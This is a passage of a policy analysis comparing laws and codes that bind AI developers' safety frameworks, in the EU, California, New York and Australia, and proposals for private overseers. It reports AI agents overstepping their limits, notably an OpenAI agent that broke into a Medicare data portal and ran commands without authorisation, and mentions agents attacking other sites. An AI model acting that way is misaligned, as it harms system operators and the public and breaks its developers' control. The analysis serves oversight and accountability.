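It is unclear whether the forum helped its members comply or attracted companies that would have published more anyway. Its members are among the largest companies in the study, and all six signed the White House commitments in the first round. Inflection, the only other company in that round, scored 37%, so signing early does not seem to explain the difference. But Inflection was also much smaller and had fewer people to write safety documents.

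### The developers' case

Developers made these promises before most governments had any rules for advanced AI. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow one approach in several countries. Companies can also revise voluntary measures quickly, which matters when a new model can make a safety test obsolete within months. By comparison, the most recent major changes to Australia's credit reporting code took three and a half years.

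Amodei argues that a company can start a "race to the top" by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly, which raises the standard for everyone else. He points to measures that he says cost Anthropic business, including strict filters against biological misuse. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, agrees that such measures came at a substantial cost.

Anthropic has also disclosed some embarrassing problems. Those discussed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* include unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. A developer that feared a fine for each admission might have been less open.

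There is some evidence that good practices spread. Six of the eight companies that make sound or image models help run a coalition that sets standards for labelling AI-generated content. But the race to the top works less well for promises to stop. Amodei believes the strategy is far more effective if the company is at the frontier, and Calvin's list of complaints includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A developer that holds this view has a strong reason to keep going when its framework requires it to pause, because its rivals might not pause.

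Amodei also cites Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

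## Laws that already hold AI developers to codes or published frameworks

The European Union backs a voluntary AI code of practice with legal duties and fines. California can penalise a large developer that departs from its own published safety framework, and New York will be able to do the same from 1 January 2027. Australia has announced mandatory standards and a regulator to enforce them, but has not yet drafted the law.

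### The European code of practice

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties under the European Union's AI Act since 2 August 2025. They must document their models, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

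The Act sets out these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how a developer can meet them, much as an APP code explains how companies should apply the APPs.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission's AI Office organised it. More than 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, criticised these workshops as privileged access. Industry therefore influenced the text but did not write it, whereas the Australian market researchers' association hired the drafter of its privacy code and worked on the text with him.

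The code was more than two months late. If it had not been ready by August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. The Australian Commissioner holds a similar power. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives judged the code adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties began.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs it agrees to:

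1. Write a safety framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it.
2. Assess each model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria, and hold back or restrict the model if they are not.
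4. Send the AI Office a report on the model that explains this decision.
5. Report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within 15 days for some other harms.

The developer still sets its own limits on acceptable risk, as in a voluntary safety framework, but must justify them to a regulator. It must also use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

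Signing is voluntary. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none of the large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the Act. Meta has the same duties as signatories but must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. An Australian research company outside ADIA is in a similar position, since the APPs still apply to it.

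The European Commission lets signatories demonstrate compliance by adhering to the code, and can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. APP codes offer companies little in return, which probably helps to explain why they have attracted only one industry, while the European code quickly attracted most of the large Western developers. Companies also avoided most of the cost of drafting the European code.

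#### Enforcement by the AI Office

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through appointed experts. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

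The fines are for breaking the Act or obstructing the regulator, not for breaking the code itself. A signatory that ignored part of the code but met its legal duties another way would not have broken the law. In practice, it would have to explain itself to the regulator, because it had said it would comply by following the code.

The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026. For the first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Even a prompt investigation would hardly have had time to end in a fine by early December. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The code is good evidence that developers will sign up to a text backed by law, but it is too early to judge whether the regulator will punish a large developer.

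### California: the developer's own words

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires each large developer to write its own framework rather than follow a common code, and the state can sue a developer that doesn't follow its framework.

SB 53 is a milder successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Unlike SB 53, the vetoed bill would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut a model down.

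Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than US$500 million in the previous year. They must:

- publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, secure model weights, respond to incidents and use outside assessors
- follow that framework, and review it at least once a year
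- publish a report when they release a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using models internally
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

A "catastrophic" risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Smaller harms fall outside the framework unless the developer chooses to include them.

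The computing-power threshold is easy to apply but may become outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. Under the law, the state's technology department is to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

Only the state Attorney General can seek the penalties, which go up to US$1 million per violation. The law expressly penalises a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about compliance with the framework, but a developer has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

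A US$1 million penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with US$500 million, the threshold for the main duties, and 0.002% for a company with US$50 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but a large developer would probably worry more about the publicity and the lawsuit than about the fine.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and lets them sue if their employer retaliates. These protections could matter more than the penalties, because the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to verify compliance, and outsiders rarely know whether a company has followed its own internal procedures.

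#### Weak promises and separate documents

California does not approve the frameworks or set a minimum level of safety. A developer must explain its thresholds and safeguards, but a lax framework that it followed honestly would probably be lawful. The developer can also change its framework, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

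The enforceable document may not be the one the public knows. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore make ambitious promises in one document and more cautious ones in the one the state enforces. SB 53's ban on misleading statements partly limits this, because it also covers false claims about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

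An early dispute depended on how a developer had worded its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied the allegation, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous. It is unclear whether the Attorney General took up the complaint.

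OpenAI may well have been sincere, but it was interpreting an unclear sentence that it had written itself, and a court would have to decide what the sentence meant before penalising anyone. SB 53 also gives cautious lawyers a reason to make the next version of a framework vaguer. A regulator that approved frameworks in advance could send ambiguous wording back to the developer.

### New York and the federal threat

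New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum penalties were US$10 million for a first violation and US$30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the legislature did so in early 2026. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, and no longer bans the release of unreasonably risky models. The maximum penalties are now US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones, and the state's Attorney General can seek them in court.

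New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. It is also setting up an AI oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will report on AI safety each year. A specialised office could learn how developers write and follow frameworks, which may be difficult for an Attorney General with many other responsibilities. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

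Both states face opposition from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down and Congress could override it. Congress has been reluctant so far, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

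Developers could find one federal rule easier to follow than several state laws. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers' frameworks would again be largely voluntary.

### Australia's changes of direction

Australia first tried voluntary guidance. On 5 September 2024 the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" and proposed ten mandatory ones for high-risk AI. The first nine, which covered matters such as risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping, were almost the same in both documents. The tenth voluntary guardrail was for organisations to consult the people their systems affected, while the tenth mandatory one would have required an assessment of whether a system complied with the other nine.

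The proposal would have treated advanced general-purpose models as high-risk, because nobody can foresee all their uses. It left open whether developers, outside assessors or government would carry out the compliance assessments. It offered three ways to make the guardrails law: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that other laws would draw on, or passing a single AI Act.

The government chose none of them. In October 2025 it replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance on six practices, and in December its National AI Plan dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. The government confirmed this approach in April 2026 in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), which described established laws as "the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks".

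The government changed its approach three months later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, a summary by the law firm Gadens, describes a move from sector-by-sector responses to a single "clear, consistent and mandatory" framework that would not try to legislate for every possibility. An Office of AI opened the same day in the Prime Minister's department to design the standards and prepare the legislation.

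The July plan was less focused on dangerous models than this might suggest. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page mentions copyright protection and energy and water rules for large data centres, but not model testing. According to Computer Weekly, data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of grid connection costs. Albanese presented the framework as a way to attract investors, who would get faster approvals and simpler compliance checks.

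The Australian Government's separate list, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, included privacy reform and the digital duty of care that Parliament has since passed. The list also reported that the AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems. So by July the government had people who could test models, but no plan to make companies submit to testing.

#### The November announcement

That changed after OpenAI disclosed in September that one of its agents had breached a government health data portal. On 12 October, a parliamentary committee on AI sent Albanese early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies got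 early access to them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

On 10 November Albanese announced safety and security rules and a regulator to enforce them. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six standards. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
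- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- respond to changes in standards and rules as the technology develops

The rules would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026). Government documents describe frontier AI only as the most advanced models of the day. That avoids the problem of a fixed computing threshold, but a company could hardly tell whether its second-best model was covered, so the legislation will need a more precise definition. The Associated Press also reports that companies would have to notify the government of security breaches and of "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

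The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Under the European code, developers normally arrange the outside evaluation themselves, so the Australian plan would give them less control over who examines their models. But the institute would need people who can do the work, and Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people were in the plan.

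The European duties had applied for more than a year and California's SB 53 for ten months when Albanese, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), called Australia a "first mover". A mandatory government assessment of every frontier model would still go further than SB 53, which lets developers decide whether to use outside assessors.

#### What the 18 recommendations would do

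The government also released 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies, and accepted all of them. It withheld the full review, apparently for national security reasons. Many of the recommendations that bear on developers are only to consider a measure. Recommendation 3, for example, is to consider mandatory reporting, within a time limit, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

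The review's ideas for criminal law go beyond anything in Australia's privacy codes. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Another is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to fit an AI agent's conduct into laws written for human intruders. That could be useful because it is unclear whether the breach of the health portal broke any Australian law.

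The review also recommends that the government train agency staff better, strengthen its cyber defences and make fewer of its systems reachable from the internet. It asks the AI Safety Institute to consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation, which partly addresses Ralson's question. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans must report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

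The parliamentary committee's final report followed in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee supported the regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI.

None of this is law. So's report says the government "has established" the regulator, but it cannot have any powers until Parliament passes legislation. Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* reported in July that the government would introduce the standards legislation in early 2027, after seeking the agreement of state and territory leaders. The safety rules are to go into the same legislation. But on 20 November EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the government had not set penalty amounts or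 a legislative timetable, and planned more consultation before drafting. The safety rules therefore seem likely to come later than early 2027, though that date is still possible.

#### Is there a place for industry codes?

The announced plan gives industry associations no role in writing or enforcing the rules. OpenAI has said it will work with the government on drafting the legislation, but commenting on a bill is different from writing a code for a regulator to approve. In the telecommunications and online safety schemes, the regulator writes a "standard" when an industry code is missing or inadequate. The AI plan appears to start with standards, without first giving industry the chance to write a code.

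The requirement to publish and maintain frameworks resembles SB 53 more than a privacy code, since each developer would write its own. It is unclear from the summaries of the announcement whether a company would break the law by departing from its framework. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the duty as one of ongoing disclosure. If the final law requires only disclosure, a developer could publish a strict framework, ignore it and face a penalty only if it broke one of the other standards.

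The bill could still include codes. The sixth standard calls for rules that change with the technology, and Parliament is unlikely to write every technical detail into a statute. The government could leave those details to the regulator, to a standards body, or to developers under the regulator's supervision. Its experience with online safety codes may make it less willing to leave them to developers.

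### How these laws differ from a privacy code

| Law | Who writes the detailed rules | Who is bound | Who checks | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian APP code | Usually a trade association; the Commissioner approves | Companies the code covers, such as an association's members | The association and the Commissioner | A$50 million or more for a serious breach; A$3.3 million for others |
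| EU code | Independent experts, with input from industry; the Commission approves | Signatories agree to the code; the AI Act binds every developer it covers | The AI Office, with outside evaluators | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | Large frontier developers | The Attorney General, with help from whistleblowers | US$1 million per violation |
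| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Each developer | Large frontier developers | A new state office and the Attorney General | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |
| Planned Australian law | Government, with frameworks from developers | Frontier companies operating in Australia | The AI Safety Institute and a new regulator | Not yet decided |

California's SB 53 makes a developer's own published framework directly enforceable, as Australian law does with a privacy code. But the Commissioner must approve a privacy code and any changes to it, and the code cannot set lower standards than the APPs. SB 53 doesn't require approval of the framework and sets almost no minimum standards for its content. It resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the government doesn't approve the rules.

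The EU approves codes, and the AI Act's duties set a minimum standard. But breaching a code is not automatically unlawful, so the AI Office has to prove a breach of the Act instead. This should make little difference for a clear failure, such as not reporting a serious incident. It could matter more if a developer used a weaker test than the code recommends and argued that the test still satisfied the Act.

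Individuals have a smaller role in all the AI laws than in Australian privacy law, which lets them complain to the Commissioner. SB 53 offers the public no comparable complaints process, and under the AI Act the formal right to complain about general-purpose models belongs mainly to companies that build on them. This is understandable because a person can rarely tell whether a developer tested a model properly, but it means regulators will depend heavily on reports from developers, evaluators and employees.

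None of these laws leaves final enforcement to industry. They give no formal role to the Frontier Model Forum or to any body like the insurers' old adjudicator, so a developer cannot escape a European fine or a Californian lawsuit by persuading its competitors to be lenient. The privacy codes don't leave final enforcement to industry either, but ADIA is supposed to look for breaches first. AI regulators will have to find many breaches without an association's help.

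## Whether the Australian design could bind AI developers

A promise to report serious incidents promptly is a good test of the Australian design because it can be applied to a recent case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September.

### The Medicare incident

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its account on documents tabled in Parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public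 data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email said the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI had found no evidence that it reached patient records.

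Staff at Services Australia saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. When Albanese made the breach public, he said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach was one of at least four affecting Australian government websites.

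OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, the company apparently did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told Services Australia. A reporting deadline alone would have shortened only the second period, so a useful clause also has to require developers to look for incidents.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any existing code.

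> **Unauthorised access by an AI model**
>
> 1. A developer must record what its models do on other people's computer systems, including during training, evaluation and internal use. It must check each record for signs of unauthorised access within 14 days.
> 2. The developer must notify the regulator and the operator of the affected system within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect unauthorised access.
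> 3. The developer must notify them even if it did not intend the access and knows of no harm.
> 4. The developer must give the regulator a full account and the relevant records within 30 days of the notification.

The Straits Times reports that new Australian laws set the same 72-hour limit for companies that suffer an intrusion. If OpenAI had followed only the second rule, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If OpenAI had also found the breach within 14 days, the deadline would have been 6 July. It is doubtful that OpenAI could have found it that quickly, because it had billions of runs to search and would have needed reliable automated checks.

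The clause penalises failing to report a breach and keeping poor records, but not the breach itself. A developer that expects to be punished for every incident has a reason not to look for incidents.

#### Association discipline

If the Frontier Model Forum, of which OpenAI is a founding member, had adopted the clause along with ADIA's disciplinary rules, it would probably have learned of the breach no earlier than the government did. ADIA's members report complaints in an annual return due by 31 August. That deadline would have fallen after OpenAI discovered the breach, but nobody had complained, so the return would not have covered it.

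In September the board could have given OpenAI seven business days to fix the problem, but OpenAI had already sent its late report, so there would have been little left to fix. The board could still have suspended OpenAI, but the other members would have been judging a failure they might soon repeat. The Straits Times also ran a headline saying that Gemini, made by Google, another founder of the forum, had hacked three companies.

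#### An industry adjudicator

An adjudicator like the one under the insurance privacy code could not have acted until someone complained. Services Australia could not have complained before 11 September, when its staff first saw the email. Members of the public would have had little to complain about, since the agent is not thought to have reached their records.

After that, an adjudicator could have helped somewhat. Services Australia had to investigate the flaw and fix its system, and a quick ruling on who should pay would have avoided a court case. But such a ruling settles only one dispute, so the operators of the other websites would have needed to bring their own complaints, which they could have done only if they knew about the breaches.

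#### Contracts and audits

Credit bureaus can make demands of lenders because lenders need their data. The closest equivalent for a frontier developer is probably a supplier of computing power. OpenAI has partnered with the Australian company NextDC on a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney. NextDC could in theory write the clause into its contract with OpenAI and send in auditors.

A data centre built around one large customer would have little reason to enforce the clause strictly, because it depends on that customer even more than Equifax depends on a major bank. An auditor might also have come at the wrong time, since a one-day audit on a random day of the year would have had about an 8% chance of falling within the 29 days when OpenAI had recorded the breach but not reported it.

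A government agency buying AI services could more easily insist on such a contract, since it doesn't need the developer's fees. But the contract would bind only developers that want government work.

#### A regulator enforcing a registered code

If the clause had been part of a registered code, OpenAI would have been breaking the law from about 15 August. The regulator would not have known this at the time either, but in September it could have demanded OpenAI's records, seen the entry from 12 August and sought a penalty for the delay. OpenAI's lawyers would have known of that risk in August, which is the main reason to think the email would have gone out sooner.

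The regulator would also have needed a staffed contact point, because no duty on developers would fix delays within government. OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox, where it went unread for a day and a half, and the rest of the government did not hear about it for another week.

### What the design would need

The market research code rests on a statutory minimum, the APPs, which apply even if the industry does nothing. Australia does not yet have an equivalent for AI incident reporting. The Privacy Act could not provide one for this case, because it deals with personal information and the agent apparently took none. Parliament would need to legislate at least a short general duty to report unauthorised access promptly. A code could then define "promptly" and "unauthorised". The safety standards that Albanese announced in November would include rapid notification, so they may provide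 that minimum.

**Companies that do not join.** The Frontier Model Forum's six members do not include xAI, Mistral AI or any Chinese developer. A clause that bound only members would leave out some companies whose agents are just as able to break into a website. The CR code binds every credit provider that takes part in the system, and an AI code could likewise bind every developer above a certain level of capability. If the clause covered only members, a company could escape it by resigning, as an expelled ADIA member escapes the stricter rules on survey data.

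**Detection without complainants.** Few people outside a developer can see what its agents do. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, almost twelve weeks late, even though Services Australia's own server had carried out the agent's instructions. The first rule of the clause therefore matters more than the deadline. Whistleblowers and outside evaluators could catch some incidents that a developer misses or hides. Operators of affected systems could catch others if developers' agents identified themselves when they visited a website.

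A binding code for AI developers needs penalties high enough for large companies to notice. The maximum penalty for an ordinary interference with privacy is A$3.3 million. A developer with annual revenue of A$50 billion takes in that much in about 35 minutes, and A$50 million in less than nine hours. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue would be more suitable, like the 5% under the digital duty of care, which for this developer would be A$2.5 billion.

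Blocking a product can cost a developer more than a fine. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June essay in which Dario Amodei argued that government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Australian privacy law lacks the top of the enforcement pyramid, and this power would supply it. It would be disproportionate for one late email but might suit a developer that repeatedly hid incidents.

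Technical expertise is the condition that money and legislation will take longest to meet. A privacy official can read a privacy policy and see what is missing, but deciding whether an AI agent's logs show a break-in is much harder. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that few people can do this work, and that a large share of them are the developers' own staff and contractors. The Australian Computer Society wants the government to set clear capability requirements for the people who do it, according to Information Age.

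**Reach over foreign companies.** OpenAI's agent reached Medicare over the internet, so a developer can cause harm in Australia without having an office or customers there. A regulator can more easily enforce a penalty against a company that does business in the country, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Both also have partners for very large data centres that still need government approval. The Straits Times reports that the breach may lead planning authorities to question such companies more closely about what they owe the community. Their business and the pending approvals give Australia some leverage over these two companies, but it has none over a foreign developer that never plans to build or sell anything there.

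The Commissioner's case against Meta shows that Australian law can reach an American technology company, but the case took more than four and a half years to settle. Pressure from Washington could also weaken a regulator's resolve. The Trump administration has already objected to Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and to its levies on platforms that carry news. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the Australian government seemed either not to expect a backlash or to have decided that voters' concern about AI mattered more.

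Reporting to a regulator is unlikely to cause much difficulty under competition law, because no company has to tell a rival anything. The risk grows when competitors punish one another or agree to delay their models. The ACCC accepted that lenders' data-sharing rules dealt with free riders, and AI developers could make a similar argument that their rules stop some companies from benefiting from others' restraint. But authorisation in Australia would not protect American companies from American antitrust law, so they would need clearance there too.

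### How AI developers differ from insurers and lenders

Some features of the AI industry should make joint enforcement easier than it was in Australia. There are so few frontier developers that an inspector could visit all of them every year, whereas Equifax began only ten audits of lenders in 2024. Developers also share a reputation. Anthropic had nothing to do with the Medicare breach, but the government responded by announcing rules for every frontier company, which gave Anthropic good reason to want OpenAI to be more careful.

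American nuclear operators had the same two advantages, and seem to have policed one another well. But regulation limited competition between them. AI developers compete hard, and can gain customers, staff and investors when a rival is embarrassed. A company may also fear that a detailed incident report will reveal what its unreleased models can do. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting much of METR's evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

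The harm may also be harder to undo. A lender can correct a credit file, and a researcher can delete a name, but if a thief copies a model's weights, no regulator can get every copy back. The privacy codes work mostly by remedying harm after it happens, so they are a poor guide to preventing harms that would be catastrophic the first time.

Secrecy and racing probably matter less for incident reporting than for most safety promises. Reporting an incident may cause a developer some embarrassment, but it does not slow its next model, and OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting. Keeping a promise to stop training, however, could make a company lose its place at the frontier. No industry code in the Australian record has made a company give up anything comparable. Reporting incidents, keeping records and admitting auditors are closer to what the privacy codes already require of companies.

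### Proposals for private overseers

If associations are too close to their members and regulators lack expertise, the state could instead supervise private bodies that supervise the developers. Several governments are moving toward this.

#### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed this for years. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) is an early version, and Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they have since updated, is a fuller one. It works as follows:

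1. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profit bodies, if they can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of one licensed regulator. It can choose which, and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements and monitors the company. The government can authorise it to collect fines.
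5. The government checks the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a private regulator whose clients perform badly.

The regulators are meant to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since all must meet the government's target. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will attract engineers and investment to overseeing AI, which they think government is badly placed to do itself.

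Their example for frontier models concerns biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every developer must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license applicants whose testing "warrants high confidence" that a model would not help people outside government make certain toxins. The group would make that general principle more specific as it learned more.

The model could spare a country of Australia's size from having to build all the expertise itself, because several governments could license the same private regulator and each set its own targets. No government seems to have adopted the full scheme.

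#### California's verifiers and their relatives

California's SB 813 originally proposed a similar arrangement. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, a legislative tracking page, the 2025 draft had the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms to write safety standards and certify AI models. By July 2026, the bill would instead create a seven-member state commission to write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise.

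The version Newsom signed on 9 September has neither. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them. No developer has to hire a verifier, but one that does can pay it market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

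That last provision gives companies a modest reason to volunteer, which Australia's APP codes largely failed to do, but it still falls well short of enforcement. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Illinois has gone further with a law, signed by Governor JB Pritzker in July, that requires major frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the Illinois bill gave auditors access to everything they reasonably need and required them to describe any material departure from the law. State officials can see the reports, and developers must publish summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

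| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Would developers have to take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Academic proposal | Yes |
| California's SB 813 | Law; the state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria | No |
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | Law; a pilot with up to five verifiers | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year |
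| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, the largest developers, twice a year |
| An AI self-regulatory organisation | No law or bill listed by Kalkar and colleagues would create one | Probably, if it followed the financial model |

#### A self-regulatory organisation

The usual model for an AI self-regulatory organisation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that most American stockbroking firms must join. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Although this is called self-regulation, it is co-regulation because a statute makes membership compulsory.

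A broker expelled from the American body can no longer deal with the public, so expulsion matters much more there than it would at ADIA or the Frontier Model Forum. But the American body has thousands of members. An AI version would have perhaps ten, and any disciplinary panel drawn from them would consist of the accused company's closest competitors. Outsiders could hold most of the seats instead, as they do on the insurers' Code Governance Committee. However, the insurers' proposed charter for that committee shows that an industry can weaken an independent majority without removing it, for example by controlling how the majority interprets the rules.

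#### Capture and the mildest overseer

An overseer that depends on a developer for money, access or staff may become reluctant to criticise it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) gives a recent example. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, it used about US$400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This does not prove that METR was lenient with OpenAI, but few non-profits could have paid for that much computing themselves.

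Kalkar and colleagues describe a less obvious form of the problem, in which an evaluator who takes no money may still look only where the developer would look, because evaluators and developers often know each other socially and think alike about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues also criticise a draft bill from Anthropic that would let government act only on an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or US$1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach caused far less harm than that. Two of the four authors work at Humane Intelligence, which might benefit from wider demand for evaluators, but the criticism seems fair.

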